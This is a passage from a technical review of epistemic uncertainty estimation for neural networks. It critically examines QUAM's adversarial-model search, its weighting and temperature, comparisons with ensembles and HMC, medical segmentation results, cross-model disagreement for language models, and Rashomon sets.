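$$\frac{4B^2}{S}\,\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\left(\frac{p(\tilde w \mid \mathcal{D})}{q(\tilde w)}\right)^{2}\right].$$

The divergence no longer appears inside the average, so this guarantee requires $q$ to cover the whole posterior, including the large part where models agree with the reference. The argument for sampling in proportion to divergence times posterior applies to the plain estimator, which requires an unknown constant.

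### The case against sampling the posterior

Schweighofer and colleagues argue that a method that only approximates the posterior cannot guarantee a low error, because nothing bounds the variance of its estimate. If $q$ is the posterior, $u/q$ is the divergence, so the claim depends on the divergence having no upper limit. In their example, the KL divergence goes to infinity as a regression network's predicted standard deviation shrinks towards zero.

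The claim is false for a bounded divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence lies between 0 and 0.69 nats, so its variance is at most 0.12. The average over 100 exact posterior draws therefore has a standard error of at most 0.035 for any posterior. A missed region with 1% of the posterior probability could add at most 0.007 to the true value.

The variance can be finite even without an upper limit. For a classifier with a Gaussian prior on its weights, the KL divergence grows no faster than the gaps between class scores, which grow at most like a power of the weights, whereas the tails of the prior fall faster than any power. The data can't make those tails heavier, because the likelihood of a classifier can't exceed 1. The variance of exact posterior draws is therefore finite, though it may be large. For 0.1% of the posterior to add 0.15 nats, its networks would need a divergence of 150 nats.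 If the reference is certain of its class, they would have to give that class a probability of about $10^{-65}$. Probably no one would want an uncertainty estimate to depend on such networks.

The better argument for the search is that practical methods don't sample the posterior. Suppose training reaches the minority networks 0.1% of the time, although they hold 5% of the posterior. An ensemble weights its members equally, because nobody knows how likely training is to produce a given network and $p/q$ therefore can't be calculated. Its estimate then approaches 0.013 as networks are added. Adding more networks doesn't remove this bias, and Theorem 1 doesn't cover it because it assumes correct weights.

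Schweighofer and colleagues' toy problem, with 63 training points in three classes, provides some direct evidence of such undersampling. At one test point, neither an ensemble of 50 networks nor 1,000 dropout samples included a network that favoured a particular class. HMC, the standard for such comparisons, and the adversarial search both found networks that gave this class more probability. Such networks were therefore part of the posterior, and the usual methods missed them. The example is tiny, with two-dimensional inputs and a hidden size of 10, but it does test whether the usual methods miss plausible models.

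### What QUAM computes

Schweighofer and colleagues first describe a method that would fit their theorem. Each of $K$ adversarial models $\breve w_k$ becomes the centre of one component of a mixture,

$$q(\tilde w) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{P}(\tilde w;\, \breve w_k, \theta),$$

and the networks for the estimate come from this mixture. The component $\mathcal{P}$ could be a Laplace approximation around the adversarial model or a Gaussian over a few directions in weight space. The reference model gets no component, because its divergence from itself is zero. That is sensible for the plain estimator, but a self-normalised estimate needs networks that agree with the reference.

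The simplest component puts all its probability on the adversarial model. The mixture is then zero everywhere else, so no finite $c$ satisfies Corollary 1. A component with some width would avoid this, but a width must be chosen for every direction. Schweighofer and colleagues could not compute a Laplace approximation for the ImageNet classifier on their hardware, even for the last layer alone.

In the experiments, QUAM uses every network that the searches pass through, including the early ones that still resemble the reference. Jebril, Pinetz and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models in Medical Image Segmentation*, apply the method to outlines of organs and tumours and write out the weights. If $\bar L_t$ is the mean training loss of network $t$ and $T$ is the temperature, then

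$$W_t = \frac{\exp(-\bar L_t / T)}{\sum_j \exp(-\bar L_j / T)}, \qquad \hat v_{\text{QUAM}} = \sum_t W_t\, D(\tilde w_t).$$

(They subtract the reference loss and the slack from each loss first, but these constants cancel.)

The formula no longer contains the density $q$, so the weights correct for how well each network fits but not for how often the search visits its region. Suppose the majority and minority networks in the example fit equally well, and half of the networks on the search path belong to the minority. The estimate is then 1.5, more than nine times the true value of 0.16. It would be correct only if 5% of the networks on the path belonged to the minority. That share depends on the learning rate, the penalty schedule and the number of steps, none of which is related to the posterior.

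Jebril and colleagues describe the weighted average as consistent, meaning it converges to the true value as the number of samples grows. That would be true if they divided by $q$, but they don't. Self-normalised sampling with this division is also biased, although Akyildiz and Míguez give a bound showing that the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/S$. The bias from leaving out $q$ remains no matter how many networks one adds.

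Schweighofer and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their appendix. They prefer to use all the networks "even though we potentially introduce a bias to the estimator", because the expected error falls as the number of samples $S$ rises. But the $1/S$ rate assumes independent draws, and consecutive steps of a search produce nearly identical networks, so a thousand steps provide much less information than a thousand independent draws.

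More search helps up to a point. On photographs of the retina, Jebril and colleagues compared the map of epistemic uncertainty with the disagreement among seven human annotators. The correlation rose from 0.56 with 2 iterations to 0.72 with 40, but reached only 0.73 with 200. We would expect this plateau if a fixed bias remained after the random error had gone. The plateau doesn't prove that such a bias exists, though, because annotators disagree partly because the images are ambiguous, and no estimate of epistemic uncertainty should match that disagreement perfectly.

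### What the temperature does

Under a flat prior, the exact posterior density of a network is proportional to its likelihood, which is $\exp(-N \bar L)$ for $N$ training examples. QUAM's weight is $\exp(-\bar L/T)$, so the two agree only if $T = 1/N$. At any other temperature, the weights are proportional to the posterior density for a training set of $1/T$ examples with the same $\bar L$.

| Experiment | Temperature | Examples it acts like | Actual examples | Relative weight if mean loss is 0.01 worse | Exact likelihood ratio |
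|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.001 | 1,000 | 60,000 | $e^{-10}$, or 0.00005 | $e^{-600}$ |
| ImageNet-O | 0.05 | 20 | 1.28 million | $e^{-0.2}$, or 0.82 | $e^{-12{,}800}$ |
| ImageNet-A | 0.005 | 200 | 1.28 million | $e^{-2}$, or 0.14 | $e^{-12{,}800}$ |
| Detecting mistakes on ImageNet | 0.0005 | 2,000 | 1.28 million | $e^{-20}$, or $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | $e^{-12{,}800}$ |

On MNIST, the worse network gets about 1/22,000 of the better one's weight, whereas the exact likelihood would give it almost none. On ImageNet-O, the two networks get almost equal weight.

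The weighting is flatter than the posterior, although the paper's notation can suggest the opposite. Schweighofer and colleagues write the weight as the posterior raised to the power $1/T$, and a power of 1,000 would make the posterior far sharper. But they approximate the posterior by $\exp(-\bar L)$, where $\bar L$ is the training loss, which their algorithm defines as a mean. With 60,000 training images, raising $\exp(-\bar L)$ to the power 1,000 is the same as raising the full likelihood to the power 1/60. If the loss were a sum, a gap of 0.01 per image between two networks would give a weight ratio of $e^{-600{,}000}$, and one network would receive nearly all the weight.

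### The case for a flattened posterior

The exact likelihood is a poor choice for weighting the networks here. On MNIST, a difference of only 0.001 in mean loss is 60 nats in total, so the best-fitting network would get practically all the weight. That network is likely to be the reference or close to it, so the estimate would be near zero even if the search had found strong disagreement. At a temperature of 0.001, the same difference in loss reduces a network's weight by a factor of only 2.7.

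Flattening also makes up for some of the volume that the formula ignores. If the data constrain 1,000 directions, a typical draw from the posterior fits about 500 nats worse than the peak, or 0.008 in mean loss on MNIST. Exact weights would give this network $e^{-500}$ times the weight of the network at the peak, although networks like it make up nearly all of the posterior. QUAM's temperature raises that factor to about 0.0002. The right amount of flattening depends on the volume of each region, which the search does not measure.

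Another reason is noise in the mini-batch losses, which had a standard error of 0.018 in the earlier example. If the weights are computed from these losses, an error of that size changes a weight by a factor of $e^{1080}$ at the exact temperature for MNIST. At a temperature of 0.001 the factor is still about 66 million, and at 0.05 it is 1.4. One pass through the full training set for each network would remove this noise, but would take a lot of computation for hundreds of networks per test point.

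The exact likelihood can also overstate the evidence. It treats the training examples as independent, so if a dataset contained ten copies of every photograph, Bayes' rule would count each photograph ten times. Raising the likelihood to the power 1/10 would correct this. Real datasets contain near-duplicates and wrong labels, but hardly enough to reduce the evidence from 1.28 million photographs to that from 20.

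Flattened posteriors, which statisticians call tempered posteriors, are common in importance sampling, and Llorente and Martino review methods that use a whole sequence of them. A tempered posterior is easier to explore than the exact one, so it can serve as the sampling distribution, and the weights $p/q$ then convert the result into an average over the exact posterior. QUAM does not make this conversion, so the quantity it estimates uses the flattened posterior in place of the exact one.

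The temperatures are hard to interpret as corrections to the posterior because of how Schweighofer and colleagues chose them. For MNIST, they tuned the settings of all the methods on one task, telling digits from pictures of clothing. For ImageNet, they searched for the best temperature in each experiment separately, and the temperatures they found differ by a factor of 100 for the same network and training photographs. A posterior depends on the model, the prior and the training data, not on the images one wants to detect. QUAM's estimate can still be useful for ranking inputs by uncertainty, since a bias that affects all inputs alike leaves their order unchanged, but its value in nats is not a reliable estimate of the average divergence over the posterior.

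## How the search compares with ensembles and posterior approximations

A biased uncertainty estimate can still rank inputs correctly, so whether QUAM is worth the computation depends on how well it performs compared with ensembles and other approximations. Any advantage should come from a weakness in ordinary training. Gradient descent learns the same easy features in every run, so separately trained networks resemble one another more than fitting the data requires.

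### How similar ensemble members are

Schweighofer and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar if they rely on the same attributes of the input and ignore the same ones. Networks with very different weights can still be mechanistically similar. A related problem is that when several features each predict the training labels, gradient descent uses all of them, since each helps to reduce the error. A network that used only one could fit equally well and would reveal the ambiguity on an input where the features indicate different labels, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network.

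In the toy problem, the 63 training points form three round clusters of 21, one per class. The test point lies outside the triangle between them, about 3.7 standard deviations from the nearest cluster centre. Both dropout and the 50-member ensemble missed networks that fit the clusters well and favour one particular class at that point.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if each training run had a 6% chance of finding such a network, all 50 runs would miss about 5% of the time. The ensemble therefore undersampled these networks only if they hold clearly more than a few per cent of the posterior. The paper plots the networks that HMC found there but doesn't give their share of the posterior.

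Schweighofer and colleagues also tested the similarity claim directly, on networks trained to read handwritten digits. They used 512 images each of digits, letters and Japanese characters. For every image and every network, they computed how much each pixel contributed to the prediction, then measured the share of the variation between networks that a single pattern could explain. A high share means the networks use nearly the same pixels. The share was lower for adversarial models than for ensemble members. The difference was pronounced for digits but marginal for letters and Japanese characters, which the networks had not been trained on.

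They explain the pattern by the greedy way training picks up features of the familiar images. But the maps could differ even if the networks had learned the same features, because each pixel map explains the class that its own network predicts. Ensemble members nearly all predict the same class for an ordinary digit, whereas the search pushes each adversarial model towards a different class, and the pixels that suggest a 3 differ from those that suggest an 8. Ensemble members disagree more often on unfamiliar images, which would account for the smaller gap observed there. Comparing maps for the same class across all the networks would distinguish between the two explanations.

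Schweighofer and colleagues also compared predictions. They ran ten adversarial models, all found for a single Japanese character, on ten ordinary validation digits. These models' predictions covered a much larger area than those of ten ensemble members, although both groups were about equally accurate on the validation set. The greater variety is a mixed result, because the training data determine the right answer for ordinary digits and one would expect good models to agree. The extra spread may partly reflect a slightly worse fit.

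### Pushing ensemble members apart

If ensemble members are too similar, one remedy is to train them together and penalise similarity. Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024), in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, describe how such repulsive ensembles work. At each step, member $i$ with weights $\theta_i$ moves in the direction

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} \log p(\theta_i \mid \mathcal{D}) \;-\; \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{\theta_i} k(\theta_i, \theta_j)}{\sum_j k(\theta_i, \theta_j)},$$

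where $k$ is a similarity score that is highest when two members are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart. The first term improves the fit and the second moves the member away from others that resemble it. An ordinary deep ensemble has only the first term. With infinitely many members and a suitable $k$, the procedure converges to the exact posterior, but a typical ensemble has five or ten.

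Repulsion between the weights of ensemble members does little to make their predictions differ, because networks with distant weights can compute the same function. Steger and colleagues therefore apply the repulsion to predictions, which requires choosing the inputs on which members should disagree. Enforcing disagreement on all possible images is impossible, and enforcing it on the training images makes the members uncertain where they should be confident. The remaining options are unlabelled images from elsewhere, or training images whose pieces have been shuffled so that the original label no longer applies.

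They tested these options on a dataset that mixes ordinary digits with artificial ambiguous ones that belong to more than one class. An ambiguous digit should have high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty, and an unfamiliar image should have high epistemic uncertainty. The score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen ambiguous digit. Most of the ensembles in the table share one trained network and differ only in their output layers.

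| Ensemble | Repulsion | AUROC, unfamiliar images against ambiguous digits |
|---|---|---|
| Five full networks | none | 0.939 |
| Ten output layers | none | 0.962 |
| Ten output layers | between weights | 0.962 |
| Ten output layers | between predictions on training images | 0.954 |
| Ten output layers | between predictions on shuffled pieces | 0.977 to 0.991 |
| Ten output layers | between predictions on letters | 0.995 |

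Repulsion helped only when it was applied to the right images. Letters were a good guess because the unfamiliar test images were clothing, Japanese characters and handwritten characters from many alphabets. Seeking diversity for all inputs in advance requires such a guess, which QUAM avoids by searching only once the test point is known. Training ensemble members to disagree about letters will also produce a high estimate of epistemic uncertainty for letters, even if the models with most of the posterior probability agree about them.

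Forced diversity can also make predictions worse. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) examines nearly 600 ensembles of classifiers trained with methods that trade the quality of each member for more diversity. These methods improved ensembles of small networks, as classical theory predicts, but harmed ensembles of the large networks in common use. Discouraging diversity was often harmless for large networks. Across more than 1,000 ensembles, switching to larger networks improved performance far more than mixing architectures or training procedures did, even though the larger networks disagreed less. Forced diversity probably harms ensembles of large networks because these networks already get most inputs right, so a member that disagrees is usually wrong.

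These results concern the quality of the averaged prediction, whereas QUAM normally keeps the reference model's prediction unchanged and uses the other models only to assess it. An adversarial model can therefore misclassify the test point and still be informative. But because it can be wrong, and the reference model is right on most ordinary inputs, its disagreement should carry limited weight.

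### Toy problems with HMC as the yardstick

In two small experiments, Schweighofer and colleagues could compare QUAM with an estimate of the posterior from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). The first used the two-moons data, in which two classes form interlocking crescents on a plane, and a network with three layers and 100 units per hidden layer. They computed the epistemic uncertainty at 6,400 points with HMC and with each of the other methods.

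All the methods showed uncertainty near the line between the crescents. In the top left and bottom right corners, far from both the data and that line, HMC found plausible networks whose predictions disagreed. Ensembles, dropout, the Laplace approximation and stochastic-gradient sampling showed little uncertainty there, because all the networks they produced predicted the same class. QUAM's results were closest to HMC's, whether the reference was the model average or a given network. Its uncertainty map is speckled because it runs a separate search at each point, while the other methods use one set of networks everywhere.

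The second experiment was a regression on noisy points from a sine curve between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. QUAM again came closest to HMC. The other methods gave too little spread between the data points and outside their range.

These tests are the most direct evidence that QUAM estimates the right quantity. But they are very small, and Schweighofer and colleagues compare the results by eye from plots, without reporting a numerical error. Plots can show that QUAM finds uncertainty in the right places, but they are weaker evidence that the values are right.

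### Handwritten digits against other images

HMC is too slow for larger networks, so the remaining experiments check whether uncertainty is higher where one would expect. Schweighofer and colleagues trained LeNet, a small image classifier, on the MNIST digits and tested whether epistemic uncertainty separates digits from four kinds of unfamiliar image. The ensemble had ten members, and dropout used 2,048 samples. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over three runs.

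| Unfamiliar images | Reference model's own entropy | Stochastic-gradient sampling | Laplace | Dropout | Deep ensemble | QUAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FMNIST) | 0.986 | 0.977 | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.988 | 0.994 |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 0.966 | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.990 | 0.994 |
| Letters (EMNIST) | 0.888 | 0.869 | 0.877 | 0.876 | 0.924 | 0.937 |
| Many alphabets (OMNIGLOT) | 0.973 | 0.963 | 0.963 | 0.965 | 0.983 | 0.992 |

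QUAM scores highest in every row, though its lead over the ensemble is only 0.004 to 0.013. Small differences between scores near 1 can matter in practice. At a threshold that classifies 95% of one group correctly, the error rate on the other group fell from 4.5% with the ensemble to 2.3% with QUAM for Japanese characters, and from 6.2% to 3.1% for the many alphabets. For letters it fell only from 45% to 41%, and the ensemble did slightly better in one of the three runs. Some handwritten letters look just like digits, so no method could separate them completely.

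The reference model's entropy needs only one pass through the network and doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty, yet it beat three of the posterior approximations on all four datasets. The Laplace approximation covered only the last layer, which may have lowered its scores. A mixture of several Laplace approximations scored between 0.920 and 0.986, close to the ensemble, but Schweighofer and colleagues could not reproduce an earlier result in which the mixture beat ensembles.

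Every method was tuned on the clothing images, so that row is not an independent test, but the other three are. The comparison with the ensemble is also fair because both methods use the same kind of network, trained on the same digits. The MNIST results are therefore good evidence of a small advantage.

### ImageNet

The ImageNet experiments are larger but harder to interpret. Schweighofer and colleagues used an EfficientNet image classifier, which labels 84.2% of ordinary test photographs correctly, as the reference model for four tasks. The first two were telling ordinary photographs from ImageNet-O (unfamiliar classes) and from ImageNet-A (hard examples of familiar classes). The third was finding the network's mistakes on ordinary photographs. The fourth was selective prediction, in which the network makes no prediction for its most uncertain cases. Selective prediction is scored by the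 area under the curve of accuracy against the share of cases kept.

| Task | Reference model's own entropy | Stochastic-gradient sampling | Dropout | Ensemble of last layers | Ensemble of ten networks | QUAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.680 | 0.562 | 0.709 | 0.753 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.792 | 0.799 | 0.827 | 0.686 | 0.874 | 0.872 |
| Finding mistakes | 0.867 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.657 | 0.780 | 0.904 |
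| Selective prediction | 0.958 | 0.931 | 0.935 | 0.911 | 0.950 | 0.969 |

On ImageNet-O, QUAM's AUROC of 0.753 is clearly better than the ensemble's 0.709, but the two methods are almost level at a threshold that classifies 95% of one group correctly. The error rate on the other group was then 77% for QUAM and 78% for the ensemble. On ImageNet-A, the AUROC values are practically equal, but the same error rate was 47% for QUAM and 38% for the ensemble, so the ensemble would have been the better choice for someone who has to catch nearly all the hard cases.

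Both special datasets consist of images chosen to fool ordinary ImageNet classifiers into confident answers. This puts the reference model's entropy at a disadvantage, because the selection favors images with low entropy. The gap between QUAM and the entropy on these two tasks is therefore larger than it would be on unfamiliar photographs in general. The other two tasks are not affected by such selection, and on them the entropy is second only to QUAM.

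Both ensembles are also unusual. One consists of ten ready-made EfficientNets with 5.3 million to 66.3 million weights, whereas the reference model has 21.5 million. Some are weaker classifiers than the reference model and can disagree with it simply because they are wrong. Their disagreement would then be a poor sign of the reference model's mistakes, which might explain why the ensemble scored 0.780 at detecting them when the entropy alone scored 0.867. The other ensemble retrained only the last layer on fixed features. This problem has a single basin, so random starts all lead to the same solution and the members could hardly differ. The search was not compared with an ensemble of several networks of the reference model's size, each trained from scratch.

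QUAM's success shows that a targeted search can find useful information in the last layer, where random restarts find almost none. It does not confirm the argument about hidden modes, because QUAM's search was also limited to that layer.

Tuning on the test datasets also favoured QUAM. Schweighofer and colleagues tuned the sampling method too, but they describe no comparable search for the ensembles. QUAM's results stayed fairly stable when they changed its settings, which limits the likely bias. Its lead of 0.044 on ImageNet-O might shrink on new data, but it probably wouldn't disappear.

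QUAM looks strongest at finding mistakes, where it beats both the ensemble and the entropy score, which takes little compute. Its margin over the entropy is narrower on the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to whether the predictions flagged first are wrong. On that measure, QUAM averages 0.650, the entropy 0.626 and the ensemble 0.300. This network's own output therefore already contains most of the information needed to find its mistakes, and QUAM adds a moderate amount.

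### Calibration and equal budgets

A classifier is well calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, and likewise at other confidence levels. The expected calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over bins of predictions with similar confidence. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, it was 0.159 for the reference model, 0.166 for dropout, 0.194 for the ensemble and 0.364 for stochastic-gradient sampling. When Schweighofer and colleagues averaged the predictions of the models that QUAM found, weighted by fit, the error fell to 0.096.

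They had not designed the method for this, so the improvement is a surprise, and its cause is unclear. Each search also continues to train the last layer on the ordinary photographs, which could change the network's confidence even without an adversarial objective. Running the same number of steps without the test point would have shown how much of the improvement comes from searching for disagreement.

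"Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models" compares methods at equal compute by counting forward passes through the network, with a backward pass, which computes the gradient, counted as two. To reduce QUAM's compute, it limits the search to the few classes to which the reference model assigns the highest probability. QUAM still outperformed dropout on ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A, even with very little compute. Dropout is a fairly weak baseline here because these networks apply it only before the last layer. The paper doesn't make this comparison with ensembles, where the result would depend on how many inputs one wants to examine.

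### Unfamiliar inputs as a test of epistemic uncertainty

All the AUROC scores for unfamiliar images rest on the assumption that epistemic uncertainty should be higher for these images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, reject this assumption. A classifier trained on cats and dogs only has to learn the features that distinguish them, and an aeroplane may happen to match dogs on those features. If all plausible classifiers then output "dog", epistemic uncertainty is low, and a correct estimate of it does badly on the test.

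The opposite error also occurs. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show objects from more than one class, so a network's uncertainty about the label is justified. Li and colleagues tested whether uncertainty separates these photographs from ones with unfamiliar classes, and found an AUROC of only around 0.6. Across 14 networks, simple uncertainty scores missed on average more than 60% of unfamiliar images at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones.

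They object to epistemic uncertainty in particular because it falls as familiar examples accumulate and the posterior narrows, while unfamiliar images remain just as unfamiliar. They demonstrated this with a Laplace approximation over the last layer of a network that distinguished aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. More training data made the approximation worse at detecting unfamiliar images, until it was almost no better than a single network.

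The objection is strongest for a last layer trained on fixed features, where enough data determine all the weights. It may not hold for a whole network, because familiar data may never determine the prediction for an input like the lion photograph. But the ImageNet version of QUAM searches a last layer of this kind, so the objection applies to its ImageNet-O score.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) gives an even simpler counterexample. A linear classifier is confident about an input far from its boundary, even if the input is also far from the training data, because all plausible boundaries put that input on the same side. The paper therefore checks its own estimates against HMC on small problems and measures the correlation. By that standard, QUAM's two toy experiments are more relevant than its four ImageNet scores, although they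 don't include a correlation measurement.

Recent benchmarks also show that a method's rank depends on the task. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many methods on ImageNet with the same type of network. A single ordinary network was highly competitive for selective prediction, but deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat it at detecting very unfamiliar images. They also tested active learning, in which the network chooses the examples that people should label next. Total uncertainty worked at least as well as epistemic uncertainty on photographs and consistently better on tabular data, although epistemic uncertainty should be ideal for this task because it is the part that more data can reduce. On the tabular data, most methods did not beat an ordinary network that chose its examples at random.

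Hofman and colleagues suggest that the problem may be the uncertainty estimates rather than the principle, since a strategy for choosing examples can only be as good as the estimates it uses. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the best measure changes with the task. Mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar images most reliably, though this advantage could depend on the kind of unfamiliar image and the test setup.

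### Medical segmentation

In June 2026, Jebril and colleagues evaluated adversarial models in another way, by comparing uncertainty with disagreement among human experts. A 512 by 512 image has 262,144 pixels, so there are $2^{262{,}144}$ possible outlines with two labels. One can run a search for each of ten digits but not for each of these outlines, so the method needs a small set of target masks. The researchers tried three kinds.

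Global extreme masks are the most direct extension of QUAM. They are two targets, one labelling every pixel as inside the structure and the other labelling every pixel as outside. Training-based masks are outlines that experts drew on other images in the training set, so the search moves towards realistic anatomy, though not this patient's. Morphology-augmented masks start from the reference model's own outline and grow or shrink it slightly, so only pixels near the edge change.

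Jebril and colleagues used two public datasets. REFUGE has 1,200 photographs of the retina, 400 of them for testing, on which seven experts outlined the optic disc and the cup within it. The prostate dataset from the QUBIQ challenge has 45 magnetic resonance images for training and only seven for testing, with outlines from six experts. For each image, they mapped the entropy of the experts' labels at every pixel and correlated this map with each method's uncertainty map. A correlation of 1 means the two maps match exactly up to scale.

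| Correlation with expert disagreement | REFUGE, epistemic | REFUGE, aleatoric | Prostate, epistemic | Prostate, aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Dropout | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Adversarial models | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.62 |

The lead is large on REFUGE. On the prostate images, test-time augmentation, which averages predictions over altered copies of the input, reached 0.37 for the epistemic part and 0.60 for the aleatoric part. Those differences are too small to mean much, given seven test images and standard deviations of about 0.13.

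The ablation, which tested each design choice in turn, shows that the result depends on the target masks. On REFUGE, the global extreme masks gave an epistemic correlation of 0.33 and the training-based masks 0.32, both lower than the ensemble's 0.41 and dropout's 0.52. The morphology-augmented masks gave 0.61. Growing and shrinking worked best with a window of three to five pixels and slightly worse with wider or narrower ones. Longer searches then raised the correlation to 0.73. The other two kinds of mask might also have improved with longer searches, but the plain extension of QUAM did not beat the standard methods in this comparison.

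A simple explanation is that experts mostly agree about the middle of a structure and disagree about its edge. A target that changes only the edge makes the adversarial models disagree there, regardless of what the training data allow. The study doesn't test how well a plain band drawn around the reference model's outline correlates with the experts' disagreement. Such a band contains no information about other models, so if its correlation came close to 0.73, the search would be adding little.

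Jebril and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' disagreement mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty, and Hofman and colleagues use distributions of human labels as a direct measure of it. A correct map of epistemic uncertainty might look quite different. For example, it might have high values on a rare deformity that all seven experts outline identically. The 0.73 is therefore evidence that adversarial models can usefully point doctors to pixels that experts disagree on, but it is little evidence of better epistemic uncertainty estimates.

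### Language models in place of posterior samples

Training even a few large language models from scratch costs too much for most researchers. Work from 2026 instead uses other language models as stand-ins for samples from the posterior.

Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, train small models to imitate a large one and measure how much the small models disagree. They state that this requires a "Proxy Posterior Assumption", that an average over the small models approximates an average over the large model's posterior. When the small models differed only in their random starting weights, they ended up almost identical, much as one would expect from the argument about ensembles. Training each on a separate part of the data reduced the estimation error from 0.32 to 0.20.

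The "ground truth" in this experiment came from three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model with random noise added to the weights. The lower error means a better match to the effect of that noise, and that effect may have little to do with which models the original training data support. The lower error also brought no practical gain in spotting wrong answers to school mathematics problems, where the AUROC was 0.785 with untrained small models and 0.784 with trained ones.

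Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, consider noisy copies of one model too similar to be informative. They compare five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers: Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. One is the reference model, and as in QUAM, its epistemic uncertainty is its average distance from the plausible alternatives. The distance has to work on whole answers, so it uses a score $s$ for how similar two answers are in meaning:

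$$\text{epistemic} = \mathbb{E}[s(r, r')] - \mathbb{E}[s(r, q)].$$

Here $r$ and $r'$ are two answers from the reference model, and $q$ is an answer from a model in the comparison set. Suppose the reference model always gives the same answer and 40% of the answers from the comparison set mean something else. If $s$ is 1 for the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the epistemic uncertainty is $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. Repeated sampling from the reference model alone would have shown no uncertainty.

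Unlike the KL divergence, this measure can be negative. If the reference model gives answer A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, two of its answers match with probability $0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52$. If all the other models always answer A, one of its answers matches one of theirs with probability 0.6. The epistemic uncertainty is then $0.52 - 0.6 = -0.08$, even though the reference model differs from the others.

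Hamidieh and colleagues tested the measure on ten tasks, including questions, translation, summaries and mathematics, and used another language model to judge which answers were correct. They compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models, so both approaches used ten samples. Adding the epistemic part to the model's own inconsistency improved the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers on every task, by up to 0.15 on questions that require combining facts from several documents. The epistemic part was most useful when the reference model was consistent but wrong. Used alone, it was often worse than inconsistency. On trivia questions, the average error rate as the model declined more questions was 0.25 with inconsistency, 0.34 with the epistemic part and 0.21 with both.

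The method worked best on tasks with one correct answer that most of the models could give. On summaries, where many texts are equally good, the models disagree without any of them being wrong. In one set of trivia tests, the gain was larger when the comparison model was bigger and more capable than the reference model. This makes sense for catching errors, but it doesn't fit the Bayesian interpretation well. A sample from the posterior is another model that the same data support, whereas a more capable model may simply have learned more.

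For the score to estimate epistemic uncertainty, the average of the models' answers has to match the true distribution of answers. Hamidieh and colleagues say this requires models that cover the plausible answers, are not near-copies of one another, and are weighted by their credibility. They weight their five models equally because the models perform about equally well. The method doesn't check how well each model fits a common set of training data, which is the condition that makes an adversarial model plausible. Nor does it search for a model that disagrees, so the score can include only disagreements that five independent companies happened to produce. If all five models were trained on web pages that contain the same false claim, they may all repeat it, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty will be close to zero.

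## Reporting the whole range of plausible predictions

All the estimates so far involve averaging over models, which requires a weight for each model. Another approach, which needs no weights, is to decide which models are plausible and report the range of their predictions at the test point. In the epidemic example, a forecaster who accepts any daily growth rate between 8% and 12% would report a range of about 1,000 to 9,000 cases after sixty days.

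### The Rashomon set

The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best loss:

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{\, w : L(w) \le L(w^{\text{best}}) + \epsilon \,\}$$

Here $L$ is the mean loss and $w^{\text{best}}$ are the weights of the best-fitting model. The name comes from a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and du Pin Calmon, 2022) traces the idea to the statistician Leo Breiman. In 2001, he retrained a small neural network 100 times from different random starts and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

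Hsu and du Pin Calmon suggest setting the tolerance by how precisely one can measure the loss. With $n$ test examples, the measurement error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and so does the tolerance on the mean loss. The tolerance on the total loss then grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, whereas a likelihood cut-off keeps it fixed. With plenty of data, the Rashomon set is therefore the looser standard. It can include a model that performs about as well as the best one on average, even if its likelihood is clearly lower.

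Predictive multiplicity occurs when models in the Rashomon set make conflicting predictions for the same input. Hsu and du Pin Calmon are mainly concerned with how this affects individuals. A lender may refuse a loan that it would have granted using an equally accurate model, and the random seed used in training may have determined which of the two models it deployed.

Two older measures count conflicting decisions. Ambiguity is the share of inputs for which at least one model in the set picks a different class from the reference model. Discrepancy is the largest share of inputs on which any single model differs from the reference model. If ten models each differ from the reference model on one of 100 inputs, and no two differ on the same input, the ambiguity is 10% and the discrepancy is 1%. Both measures can exaggerate small differences, because two models that predict probabilities of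 0.49 and 0.51 make opposite decisions even though they nearly agree.

### Rashomon capacity

Hsu and du Pin Calmon therefore measure the spread of the probabilities themselves. Let $p_m$ be model $m$'s prediction at the test point, and let $\pi_m$ be a weight for that model. Their measure, Rashomon capacity, is $2^C$, where

$$C = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{q}\, \sum_m \pi_m\, \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, q)$$

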